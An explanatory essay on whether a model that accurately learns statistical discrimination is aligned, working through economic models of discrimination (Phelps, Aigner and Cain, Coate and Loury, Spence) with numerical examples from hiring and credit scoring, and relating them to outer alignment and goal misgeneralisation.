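# When a model faithfully learns statistical discrimination, is it aligned or misaligned?

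## What do "statistical discrimination" and "aligned" mean?

Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of a group they belong to, because information about the individual is incomplete. The idea comes from labour economics, where Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 used it to explain how employers with no dislike of any group could still treat members of different groups differently. A machine-learning model can do the same whenever a group label, or something that correlates with it, improves its predictions. In AI, a system is "aligned" when it does what the people responsible for it want it to do.

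Suppose a firm that hires customer-support staff has several years of records showing each past employee's entry-test score, group (A or B), and supervisor's rating after a year in the job. The firm trains a model on these records to predict the rating, and ranks new applicants by the prediction. Two people apply with the same test score, one from each group. The model rates the applicant from group A higher, because past employees from group B did somewhat less well on average than those from group A with the same score, and the test is too imprecise to make group irrelevant to the prediction. When the firm later checks how its new employees did, it finds that the predictions were correct on average in both groups, though far off for some individuals.

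The model met the only standard the firm set. Yet many people would say that it wrongly treated the applicant from group B, who earned the same score but ranks lower because of how other people performed.

*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) provides some evidence on how common that reaction is. The researchers told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. The statistically correct answer is the man, since most doctors are men and nurses perform some minor surgery too. But 93% of participants answered that the two were equally likely. They also gave a stranger who chose the man an average of 2.28 out of 7 on a scale that combined fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. When other participants estimated the probabilities themselves, their estimates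 were unequal, much as Bayes' theorem requires. But participants were roughly neutral about a stranger who made the same kind of judgement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers.

In *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, Kuhn and Osaki (2023) studied hiring, which is closer to the firm's case. They asked 642 respondents in the United States to rate the fairness of an employer's choice between a Black and a white applicant. When the employer relied on good statistics from other local businesses, the average rating was slightly fairer than neutral. When the employer relied on a neighbour's hearsay, it was about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. Conservatives were much more accepting than moderates and liberals. Many economists also see statistical discrimination as efficient and fair when the information behind it is unbiased, according to *Fair Discrimination* (O'Leary, Schweighofer-Kodritsch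 and Sørensen, 2025), a registered plan for an experiment. So the objection to the firm's model is common but far from universal, and it seems to depend on the occupation and the quality of the evidence.

### Four kinds of discrimination

The same unequal treatment can have different causes, and economists have separate names for them. The oldest in the modern literature is taste-based discrimination, from Gary Becker's 1957 work, in which the decision-maker treats people differently because of a preference for or against their group, not because of a belief about the individual. For example, a manager at the firm discriminates by taste if she expects applicants from group B to do the job just as well but turns them down because she doesn't like working with them.

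Statistical discrimination requires no such dislike. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as using observable characteristics as a proxy for characteristics that matter to the outcome but that the decision-maker cannot observe. The manager cannot observe how well an applicant will perform, but she knows the applicant's group and test score. Economists call the test score a signal, meaning an observable fact that carries information about an unobserved quality. If, like the firm's model as described, she marks the applicant from group B down by exactly as much as the difference in past performance warrants, her discrimination is statistical and accurate.

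Suppose instead that she believes the gap between the groups is twice its actual size, or believes in a gap that doesn't exist. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) call discrimination based on such mistaken beliefs inaccurate. The mistake need not come from prejudice. In one of their examples, an employer has accurate beliefs about two groups in the general population but doesn't know that the applicants from one group are unusually able. They also reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, and found that about 62% distinguished taste-based from statistical motives, while fewer than 7% considered the accuracy of beliefs in their analysis. In older work, then, "statistical discrimination" usually means the accurate kind, and a reader has to check whether anyone tested the accuracy or just assumed it.

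Systemic discrimination is harder to locate, because the person or model making the decision may apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose the firm removes the group label and adds a reference from each applicant's last employer. Those employers wrote weaker references for people from group B than for equally able people from group A. The model now gives equal references equal weight, but applicants from group B still rank lower. The disparity comes through the references, a characteristic other than group that discrimination elsewhere has shaped.

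*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) formally defines direct, total and systemic discrimination. Let D(g, s) be the decision on a person from group g with signal s. *Direct* discrimination occurs at s if people with that signal are treated differently depending on their group, so that D(A, s) ≠ D(B, s). *Total* discrimination occurs if people from the two groups who have the same underlying qualification face different chances of each decision. *Systemic* discrimination is the disparity among equally qualified people that would remain if both groups faced the same rule D. Taste-based discrimination and statistical discrimination, whether accurate or not, are both sources of direct discrimination.

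How much discrimination a researcher finds depends on how they define "qualification". If it means the signal itself, there is no systemic discrimination by definition, because a single rule treats equal signals equally. If it means true productivity, the biased references count as systemic discrimination. If it is a constant, so that everyone counts as equally qualified, total discrimination is the raw gap between the groups. Two people can therefore examine the same hiring data and disagree about whether it shows discrimination, without either making an arithmetical error.

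### What a correspondence experiment can detect

Much of the evidence on hiring discrimination comes from correspondence experiments. Researchers send invented applicants' résumés to real job openings and count how often employers call each applicant back. The résumés match in everything except a cue to group membership, usually the name. The best-known example is a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Earlier audit studies sent pairs of real people to apply. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, recounts the objection that led researchers to use invented applicants instead, which was that no two people match on everything an employer might notice. With invented applicants, the researcher controls everything the employer sees, so a difference in callback rates larger than chance would produce is evidence that the group cue itself changed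 how employers treated the applicants.

A researcher cannot tell from a gap in callbacks alone why an employer treats two groups differently. The same gap can come from an employer who dislikes one group but believes both are equally productive, one who dislikes nobody and correctly believes that average productivity differs, one whose belief is wrong, or one who thinks a given résumé is a less reliable guide for one group than for the other. Bohren and colleagues draw this as a curve, where each point is a combination of preferences and beliefs that produces the same amount of discrimination. With callback data, a researcher can at best identify which curve an employer is on. To find the point on the curve, she needs further evidence, such as a direct measurement of the employer's beliefs. To tell whether those beliefs are accurate, she also needs data on how the groups perform.

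Because the résumés are identical, the experiment also leaves out whatever made real résumés differ. Bohren, Hull and Imas measured that part with a design they call an iterated audit. They had hiring managers rate three sets of résumés. The first had distinctively white names, and the second had distinctively Black names with work experience drawn from the same distribution. The third also had Black names, but its work experience reflected the lower rate at which Black applicants had got through entry-level hiring in an earlier audit study. The first two sets got nearly the same ratings, so an ordinary correspondence experiment, which compares only those two, would have found almost no difference. The third set scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first.

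Anyone can run the same kind of test on the firm's model by submitting two applications that differ only in group and comparing the predictions. The test would reveal direct discrimination, but by itself it would not show whether the model's inference is accurate, just as callbacks do not show whether a manager's is. Accuracy is easier to check for the model, because the firm can get the model's prediction for any applicant and compare it with the outcome, whereas it has to ask a manager what they believe. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) builds on this difference, proposing rules that constrain a decision-maker according to the machine-generated belief behind the decision.

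### Objective, target and intention

In the firm's project, the training objective, the target and the supervisor's rating are easy to confuse. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, here the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded ratings. The target is the real-world quality the firm wants to predict, which is how well a person would do the job. The supervisor's rating is only a proxy for the target. If supervisors mark down employees from group B out of dislike, a model can predict the ratings perfectly and still be wrong about performance. The supervisors' taste then affects the ranking through the data, although the model itself has no tastes.

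The intended behaviour is what the people entitled to direct the system want it to do, whether or not the training objective states it. It can include much more than a good forecast. The firm presumably wants to stay within the law, and it may want applicants with equal scores to have equal chances, even if nobody told the engineers this. Developers of general-purpose models write down some of their intentions in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a behaviour specification, a document defining how a model should act in various situations. A firm with a ranking model probably has no such document. Its intentions then have to be inferred, partly from what its managers would say about cases they never considered, and accounts differ on whether only the firm's intentions count.

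*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named two points at which alignment can fail. *Outer* alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended, and *inner* alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained model pursues. In the paper's example of an inner failure, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the agent could learn either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the first goal would head for a door, while an agent with the second would head for the red objects. The second agent fails on inner alignment because it learned a different objective from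 the one it was trained on, even though the training objective was fine.

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment only for models that themselves search for options that score well on an internal objective. A model that ranks job applicants may not do this. Later papers describe a broader version. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use that term for cases in which a learned program competently pursues a goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations, even though the specification was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates the outer failure with "goal misspecification" and holds that either misspecification or misgeneralisation is enough for misalignment.

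The distinction applies loosely to the firm. Suppose nearly all the strong employees in its records came in through staff referrals, and the model in effect learned to reward a referee's name on the form. That works well on the old records but stops working when the firm starts asking every applicant for a referee. This is the counterpart of an inner failure, because the objective of predicting the rating stayed the same, but the model did not learn it in a form that still worked after the change.

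A model that *faithfully* learns statistical discrimination has, by assumption, no such defect. It learned what the objective rewards and keeps doing that with new applicants, so any misalignment must be between the objective and what the firm intended. There is uncontroversially a mismatch if the ratings are a biased record of performance. The firm then asked for the wrong quantity, and its managers would probably agree once someone pointed it out. The case is contested when the ratings are sound and the inference about group B is accurate. One manager says the firm wanted the best available forecast of performance. If she is right, the objective expressed the firm's intention and the model fulfils it. Another says the firm wanted the best forecast that treats applicants with equal scores equally. If he is right, the objective left out part of what the firm meant, and further training on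 it won't help, because it rewards only lower prediction error and using group membership lowers prediction error.

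## Why does a predictor trained for accuracy use group membership?

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compared an employer to a traveller choosing where to eat in a strange town. If the traveller thinks the hotel restaurant is the worse choice at least half the time, and finding out more is too much trouble, it makes sense to always eat elsewhere, even though the hotel would sometimes be better. An employer can reason the same way about groups of applicants. Phelps then expressed this argument as a small statistical model, which also explains the firm's ranking.

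### The model

Let q be an applicant's skill, measured in points. Within group g, skill is normally distributed with mean μ_g and variance s². The employer sees the applicant's group and a test score y, which equals q plus a random error. The error is independent of skill, averages zero and has variance n².

Suppose the employer starts from the group mean and moves some fraction w of the way towards the score, so that the estimate is μ_g + w(y − μ_g). If w is too small, the estimate ignores real differences between the applicant and the group's average. If w is too large, it passes on the test's errors. The expected squared error is (1 − w)²s² + w²n², and setting its derivative to zero gives w = s²/(s² + n²). The best estimate is therefore

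estimate of q = [s²/(s² + n²)] × y + [n²/(s² + n²)] × μ_g

Because skill and test error are both normally distributed, no curved rule predicts skill better than this straight line. The noisier the test, the closer the estimate stays to the group mean, whatever the score. If the test is perfect, the group mean has no effect on the estimate.

In the first textbook case, the groups differ only in their averages. If the mean is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and both variances are 100, the score and the group mean each get a weight of one half. An applicant who scores 70 then gets an estimate of 65 in group A and 60 in group B. The expected squared error is 50 in both groups. The 5-point gap depends on the quality of the test as well as the difference in means. If the noise variance doubled to 200, the gap would grow to 6.7 points.

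### Why training arrives at the same estimate

Minimising squared error leads the firm's model to this formula without anyone supplying it. If a model makes the same prediction c for everyone with the same inputs, its average squared error on those people is the variance of their outcomes plus the squared distance between c and their average outcome. Only the second part depends on c, so the error is smallest when c equals that average. For people from group A who scored 70, predicting their average outcome of 65 gives an error of 50, while predicting 62.5 gives 56.25. A learner that can vary its prediction by score and group will therefore move towards the average outcome for each combination, and in Phelps's model those averages are the estimates above.

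Aigner and Cain's *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) points out that Phelps's formula is a least-squares regression, which an employer could estimate by evaluating workers after hiring them. The firm did this with its supervisors' ratings. If the ratings are right on average for each combination of score and group, their random errors don't make the estimates systematically too high or too low.

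How flexible the learner has to be depends on the data. In the case above, a regression with one term for the score and one for the group is enough. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result for large neural networks in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. If a network's predictions are systematically too high or too low for a sizeable group that a smaller network can pick out, adding the smaller network to the larger one could correct the predictions and lower the error. Because the error can't fall below zero, the added capacity can produce a large improvement at only a few network sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest squared error has at most small systematic errors for such groups. This applies even to groups that nobody has labelled, including combinations such as older applicants from one town.

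The result concerns the best network of a given size, not the one that ordinary training finds. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding from it that optimisation automatically produces fairness. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) criticises the result as non-constructive because it assumes a perfect optimiser over a class of networks too large to search.

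Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a bound on miscalibration that holds for any model, however it was trained. A model is calibrated if, among people who get the same score, the same share have the predicted outcome in every group. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the average departure from calibration is at most four times the square root of the model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best possible predictor with access to the group label. So a model close to the best achievable accuracy can't be far from calibrated, on average, for any of the groups. Where the groups differ as they do in the first case, a model can only get that close by using information about group membership, from the label or another source.

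### Removing the group label

The obvious remedy is to delete the group column. Phelps considered an employer who cannot see an applicant's group, and mentioned that the Boston Symphony Orchestra held auditions behind a screen.

If the groups in the first case are the same size, skill and score both average 55 across all applicants. The variance of skill is 125, with 100 from variation within each group and 25 from the difference between the group means. The variance of the score is 225, because the test adds noise with a variance of 100, and the covariance between score and skill is 125. The best linear predictor using the score alone therefore gives it a weight of 125/225, or 0.556, and predicts 55 + 0.556 × 15 = 63.3 for both applicants who scored 70. The mean squared error rises from 50 to 55.6.

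The weight on the score has gone up from 0.5, even though the test is no better, because a high score is now evidence of both high skill and membership of group A. By Bayes' rule, someone who scored 70 has a 68% chance of being from group A. Weighting the two earlier estimates, 65 and 60, by the chances of each group gives 63.4, almost exactly the straight line's prediction. People with equal scores now get equal predictions, but those predictions still depend on an inference about group, which now affects everyone through the score. A rule that kept the weight at 0.5 and gave everyone the average of the two group adjustments would have a higher error, 56.25, so training for accuracy won't produce it. The predictions are also, on average, 2.2 points too low for group A and 2.2 too high for group B.

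Liu and colleagues give a general formula for the accuracy lost by deleting the group label. Under squared error, the loss is the variance of the group-aware predictions among people whose other inputs are identical, averaged over everyone. In the example, the two group-aware predictions are always 5 points apart, so the loss depends only on how well the remaining inputs predict a person's group. If they didn't predict it at all, the loss would be 6.25. The test score predicts it slightly, which reduces the loss to 5.6. If the remaining inputs predicted group perfectly, the loss would be zero, because deleting the label wouldn't change the predictions.

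Many weak proxies can together identify group membership almost perfectly. Suppose the application form also has 101 yes-or-no items unrelated to skill within either group. For each item, 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes, independently of their other answers. Guessing someone's group from one item is right 60% of the time, so an auditor who checked the items one at a time would find none that came close to identifying anyone's group. But going by the majority of 25 items is right about 85% of the time, and by the majority of all 101 about 98%. A model that uses all 101 can bring its mean squared error back below 51, and most pairs of applicants who score 70 will again get estimates close to 65 and 60.

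Real proxies overlap, since people who share a postcode often went to the same schools, so 101 of them would carry less information than this. But some are individually much stronger. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of US mortgage applicants, infers race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and cites earlier work showing that using both predicts better than using either alone. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) rejects omitting the sensitive variable as a way to achieve fairness, because other features will generally encode it redundantly.

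Liu and colleagues used logistic regression on census data for 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. Another column in the dataset records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so deleting the gender column removes little information about gender.

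### When the test is noisier for one group

Group membership can improve predictions even when both groups have the same average skill. In the second textbook case, both groups have a mean of 60 and a skill variance of 100, but the noise variance is 100 for group A and 300 for group B. Because the test is less reliable for group B, the employer gives the score a weight of 0.25 for that group and 0.5 for group A. This keeps estimates for group B closer to the mean, whether the score is high or low. An applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 70 if from group A and 65 if from group B, while an applicant who scores 40 gets 50 if from group A and 55 if from group B.

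Phelps mentioned this possibility only briefly. In his second case, skill varies more among Black applicants, so their scores are more informative than those of white applicants. Aigner and Cain thought this implausible, partly because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. They instead built their models on the assumption that the test is noisier for Black applicants.

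If the employer pays everyone their estimated skill, the differences in this case cancel out and both groups earn 60 on average. They don't cancel if the employer hires only applicants with high estimates. If the cutoff is an estimate of 65, an applicant from group A needs a score of 70 and one from group B needs 80. The firm then hires about 24% of group A and 16% of group B, although the two groups are equally skilled. With a cutoff of 75, the shares fall to 1.7% and 0.13%. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which, as applicants per job increase, the probability that every job goes to the group employers have better information about approaches one. A firm that uses predictions to draw up a shortlist also selects only from the top, so its model can produce this disparity while being right on average about everyone it ranks.

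Aigner and Cain's other explanation for unequal pay is risk aversion. Their employer values a worker at estimated skill minus a penalty proportional to the remaining uncertainty about that skill, measured as a variance. In the second case the variance is 50 for group A and 75 for group B. If the penalty is a tenth of the variance, an applicant who scores 60 is worth 55 if from group A and 52.5 if from group B, and the groups' average pay differs by the same 2.5 points. A model trained on squared error outputs only the estimate, so any penalty would have to come from whoever acts on the predictions.

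Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain much of the actual wage gap. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too large a difference for risk aversion alone. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and a large wage penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. The model also implies that at low scores (below 50 in this example) the group with the noisier test earns more, and they knew of no data showing that.

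The evidence for the unequal precision itself is better. Blattner and Nelson linked credit reports to data on race, ethnicity and income, and checked how well a widely used credit score predicted default. Lenders never see whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so the researchers looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above one who defaults. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. Using a model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants, compared with 1.7 times in the numerical case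 above.

Inferring race from names and addresses misclassifies some people, but when Blattner and Nelson used self-reported race for approved borrowers, the result for minority applicants was only slightly smaller. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports larger racial gaps in average credit scores than earlier work based on zip codes did, so misclassification may also hide part of the difference in precision.

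Blattner and Nelson also tried to close the gap in accuracy by training separate models for each group and by giving the smaller group more weight in training, but neither helped much. About half the gap came from the contents of the credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, short histories or past defaults, and predictions from such files are less accurate for anyone. Blattner and Nelson's model of lending implies that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half.

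The failure of separate models also limits how far the first numerical case applies to credit. In that case, using the group label removed a tenth of the total error. In the credit data, knowing an applicant's group added little once the model had the rest of the file. Blattner and Nelson favor the explanation that the same facts predict default in much the same way for both groups.

### What economists call "economic discrimination"

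Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity. In the model, each worker's pay equals their expected productivity, so each group earns, on average, what it produces. The two applicants in the first case both scored 70, but the employer rightly expects 65 from one and 60 from the other, so by this standard treating them differently isn't discrimination. In Aigner and Cain's view, paying them the same would discriminate against the more productive group.

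The standard compares workers by what the employer can predict, and comparing them by actual skill gives a different result. In the first case, two workers with a true skill of 60, one from each group, will both average 60 on the test, but the expected estimate is 60 for the worker from group A and 55 for the worker from group B. The gap is the same at every level of true skill. Aigner and Cain showed this and called it "profoundly disturbing", but they kept their definition, adding that pay in line with expected productivity isn't necessarily good social policy. They took some comfort in the thought that the gap should shrink as employers learn more about each worker.

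Phelps wrote that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." His model takes the difference between the group means as given. Aigner and Cain attributed that difference mainly to discrimination in schooling and other training before people reach the labour market, although employers' decisions can also contribute to it.

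## What if the predictions help to create the group difference?

In a 1973 paper, Arrow argued that employers' expectations can create and sustain a gap between group averages even if the groups start out identical. In his model, as Fang and Moro describe it, a firm pays a fixed cost to check whether a worker has the skills for a skilled job. When few members of a group are skilled, the firm pays for more checks per skilled worker it finds, so it pays that worker less. If a skilled worker produces 10 and a check costs 1, competition sets the wage at 8 when half the group is skilled and at 6 when a quarter is. The lower wage gives people in that group less reason to acquire the skill, so fewer of them do, which makes the employers' low expectation correct.

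Fang and Moro point out that unskilled workers in this model shouldn't agree to take the skilled job, because they earn nothing in it once the firm has checked them. The model also has employers paying two groups differently for the same work, which is a flagrant breach of equal-employment law and fairly easy to detect. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, therefore rebuilt the argument with equal pay within each job, so that employers discriminate only in deciding who gets the better job.

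### Two beliefs that both come true

This example has the same structure as one of Coate and Loury's, but different numbers. Groups A and B are identical. Before applying for a job, each person decides whether to train for it. The cost of training is spread evenly across people between 0.2 and 1, and the job is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, trained or not. An employer gains 1 by hiring a qualified (trained) applicant and loses 1 by hiring an unqualified one. Employers can't see who trained, but they do see each applicant's test result. Qualified applicants pass with probability 0.4 and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified applicants get an unclear result with probability 0.3 and otherwise fail.

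Everyone who passes is qualified and everyone who fails is unqualified, so the employer only has to decide whether to hire applicants with unclear results. If a share π of the group trained, the chance that such an applicant is qualified is 0.6π / (0.6π + 0.3(1 − π)), by Bayes' rule. Hiring these applicants is profitable on average if that chance is above one half, which means π must be above one third.

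People decide whether to train based on how employers treat unclear results. If employers accept them, a trained person always gets the job and an untrained person gets it 30% of the time, so training is worth 0.7. Everyone whose training cost is below 0.7 trains, which is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8, or 62.5% of the group. If employers reject unclear results, a trained person gets the job 40% of the time and an untrained person never does, so training is worth 0.4 and 25% of the group trains.

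| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of training | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group that trains | 62.5% | 25% |
| Chance that an unclear applicant is qualified | 77% | 40% |
| Share of the group that gets the job | 74% | 10% |
| Employer's profit per applicant | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Both columns are self-sustaining. With 62.5% of group A and 25% of group B qualified, employers can keep accepting applicants with unclear results from group A and rejecting those from group B indefinitely, and be right about both groups. A model trained on full and accurate data from this market would give an unclear applicant a 77% chance of being qualified if from group A and 40% if from group B. Those predictions would be calibrated, but the data would not show that the two groups face the same training costs, or that group B would train at the same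 rate as group A if employers treated it the same way.

A small difference in employers' beliefs can create a large difference between the groups. Suppose employers initially believe that 35% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. They accept unclear results from A but reject them from B, so 62.5% of the next cohort in A train, compared with 25% in B. The initial five-point difference may have been an error or a real difference that has since disappeared, but it has led to a lasting gap of 37.5 points.

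Compared with the low outcome, the lenient rule would leave every member of group B at least as well off, and employers would earn about five times as much per applicant from that group. But no employer can bring about this change alone, because Coate and Loury's workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's rule doesn't affect whether they train. An employer who began accepting unclear applicants from group B would find that only 40% were qualified, and would lose an average of 0.2 on each. This reasoning assumes that each employer is a small part of the market. If one company's model screened applicants for most employers, changing its rule would change the value of training, and the company's old data would not show this effect.

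Fang and Moro call the low outcome a coordination failure, and note that the groups in this model don't affect each other, so group A loses nothing if group B catches up. They contrast it with a later model by Moro and Norman in which production needs both skilled and unskilled workers and firms compete on wages. When more of group A trains, skilled work becomes less scarce and its pay falls relative to unskilled work, so group B has less reason to train. The groups can then end up specialising in different jobs, and their interests conflict.

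### What a quota does

Coate and Loury asked whether a temporary quota could remove the stereotype for good. Their quota requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. Before the quota, employers in the example give the job to 74% of group A and 10% of group B. The quota's effect depends on how large group B is.

Suppose the groups are equal in size. Employers lose least by first accepting unclear applicants from group B, which raises its share to 47.5%. To close the remaining gap, they turn away some unclear applicants from group A, losing an average of 0.54 on each, because hiring applicants from group B who failed would lose them 1 on each. Group B now faces the lenient rule, so 62.5% of its next cohort trains. Group A's training rate drops temporarily, to 42% in the next cohort, because employers are rejecting some of its unclear applicants. After a few rounds, both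 groups settle at 62.5%. The quota then no longer constrains anyone, so the government can repeal it without any effect.

Now suppose group B makes up less than 35% of applicants. Closing the gap by hiring a smaller share of group A would mean turning away several good applicants for each extra group B hire it avoided, so employers prefer to hire people from group B who failed the test. At first they have to hire half of those who failed. An untrained member of group B then has a 65% chance of getting the job, while a trained one is certain to get it, so training is worth only 0.35, less than under the strict rule. Fewer people train, employers have to hire still more of those who fail, and the share of group B who are qualified falls from 25% to 12.5%, where it stays. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers think less of group B than they did before the quota, and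 their belief is accurate, as it was before.

Coate and Loury proved that this can happen under much more general assumptions about costs and test scores. They also found that, roughly speaking, a quota is sure to work if employers can learn little from the test about who trained, or if the average person would find training a poor investment even with the strongest incentive employers could give.

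The harmful outcome looks somewhat fragile. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) set up both cases in a laboratory. Participants easily reproduced the good outcome, but where theory predicted the patronising outcome, they invested more than predicted. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) also cites earlier work showing that patronising equilibria disappear if people choose how much to train, instead of just whether to train.

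Craig and Fryer have a different reason to doubt quotas. In their model, firms also make an investment that workers can't directly observe, such as flexible hours or support for minority staff, and workers decide whether to train and apply partly based on what they expect from firms. Suppose all employers had dropped their prejudices when the US Civil Rights Act became law in 1964. Group B would recover in Coate and Loury's model, but in Craig and Fryer's, people who still expected hostile workplaces might continue to avoid training, and employers would soon return to a low opinion of them. Craig and Fryer offer suggestive evidence that policies work better when they address both employers and workers. Two training programmes that also matched young people with employers raised earnings by about 30%, compared with an average of 9% for 207 others. The programmes differed in many other ways,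 so this is weak support for the theory.

Coate and Loury considered a simpler rule than a quota, requiring employers to treat equal test results equally. Both groups would then have the same reason to train. If the groups are the same size, 43.75% of all applicants are qualified at the start. This is above one third, so employers would accept every unclear result and group B would catch up. But if group B made up more than about 78% of applicants, the overall qualified share would be below one third. Employers would then reject every unclear result, and the qualified share of group A would fall to 25%, the same as group B's. Coate and Loury set the rule aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything an employer relied on. This is less of an obstacle when a model ranks applicants from recorded inputs.

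### Tests, training and credentials

In the worked example, the test is equally good for both groups, so the gap comes from luck or history. In 1983 Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed that if the test is noisier for one group, a gap in skill arises even when there is only one possible outcome. In Fang and Moro's presentation of the model, a worker's skill is q = a + bX, where a is innate ability, X is the amount of training and b is the skill each unit of training adds. Innate ability has the same distribution in both groups. Training costs cX²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Employers pay each worker a wage equal to their estimated skill.

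An extra unit of training raises a worker's expected score by b but raises the estimate by only wb, where w is the weight that Phelps's formula puts on the score. The worker therefore trains until the cost of another unit, cX, equals wb, and so chooses X = wb/c units. In the previous section's case, the weight is 0.5 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If b is 1 and c is 0.05, members of group A choose 10 units of training and members of group B choose 5. If average innate ability is 60 in both groups, average skill and average pay both become 70 in group A and 65 in group B.

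So once people respond to unequal noise, the second textbook case turns into the first. Both groups train less than the 20 units that would be worthwhile with a perfect test. When someone trains, part of the benefit goes to the rest of the group, because employers who know the group trains more start from a higher average for all its members. The person who trains gets no reward for that part.

Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job-market signalling shows another way employers can come to treat identical groups differently. Spence separates signals, which applicants can change at a cost, from indices, such as race or sex, which they can't. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others 2, in the same proportions in both groups. Acquiring y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and doesn't make anyone more productive. Employers pay 2 to people with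 at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

Meeting the requirement raises pay by 1. Each required unit costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5, so only the more productive workers will meet a requirement between 1 and 2 units. Any requirement in that range separates the two types perfectly, and employers always find that they paid people what they were worth. They might require 1.1 units from group A and 1.9 from group B. The productive members of group B then spend 0.95 to get the same wage that their counterparts in group A get for 0.55. Nobody in group B stops at 1.5 units, so employers never meet anyone whose work would make them question the higher requirement.

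A model trained on this market doesn't have to reproduce the double standard. Everyone in either group with 1.1 or more units of education produces 2, so a single cutoff at 1.1 predicts productivity perfectly without the group label. If employers adopted that cutoff, the more productive workers in group B could stop at 1.1 too, and the predictions would still be right. But any cutoff between 0 and 1.1 fits the data equally well. If a model put it halfway, at 0.55, the education would be worth getting for less productive workers as well, and the predictions would fail once people responded to them. Treating the groups differently sustains itself in both Spence's market and Coate and Loury's, but the group label improves accuracy only in Coate and Loury's.

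### When applications become less informative

Spence's argument depends on the signal being easier for better workers to produce, and generative AI has made one common signal easy for everybody to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and mid-2024 on Freelancer.com, a large site for short-term work. They used a language model to score how closely each written proposal was tailored to the job.

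Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

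Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to the earlier period to simulate the market, assuming that the written signal disappears completely. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Other studies also find that generative AI makes it harder to judge candidates. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improve cover letters, most of all for weaker applicants, but make them less informative. The better letters didn't win more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters don't care much about. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones, according to a summary by Columbia Business School.

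A weaker signal increases the weight on group averages. In Phelps's formula, the weight on the signal equals the square of its correlation with skill, and the group average gets the rest. Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability before language models. If tailoring were an employer's only signal, it would get a weight of 0.30 and the group average 0.70. If average skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, two applicants with equal signals, one from each group, would then get estimates 7 points apart. As the correlation falls to zero, the difference rises to the full 10 points.

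The effect on hiring can be larger than the effect on estimates. If the firm uses the earlier test with noise variance 100 and hires everyone with an estimate above 60, it hires half of group A and 7.9% of group B. If the noise variance rises to 300, the firm still hires half of group A but only 2.3% of group B, because a good score now raises a person's estimate less far above the group's low average.

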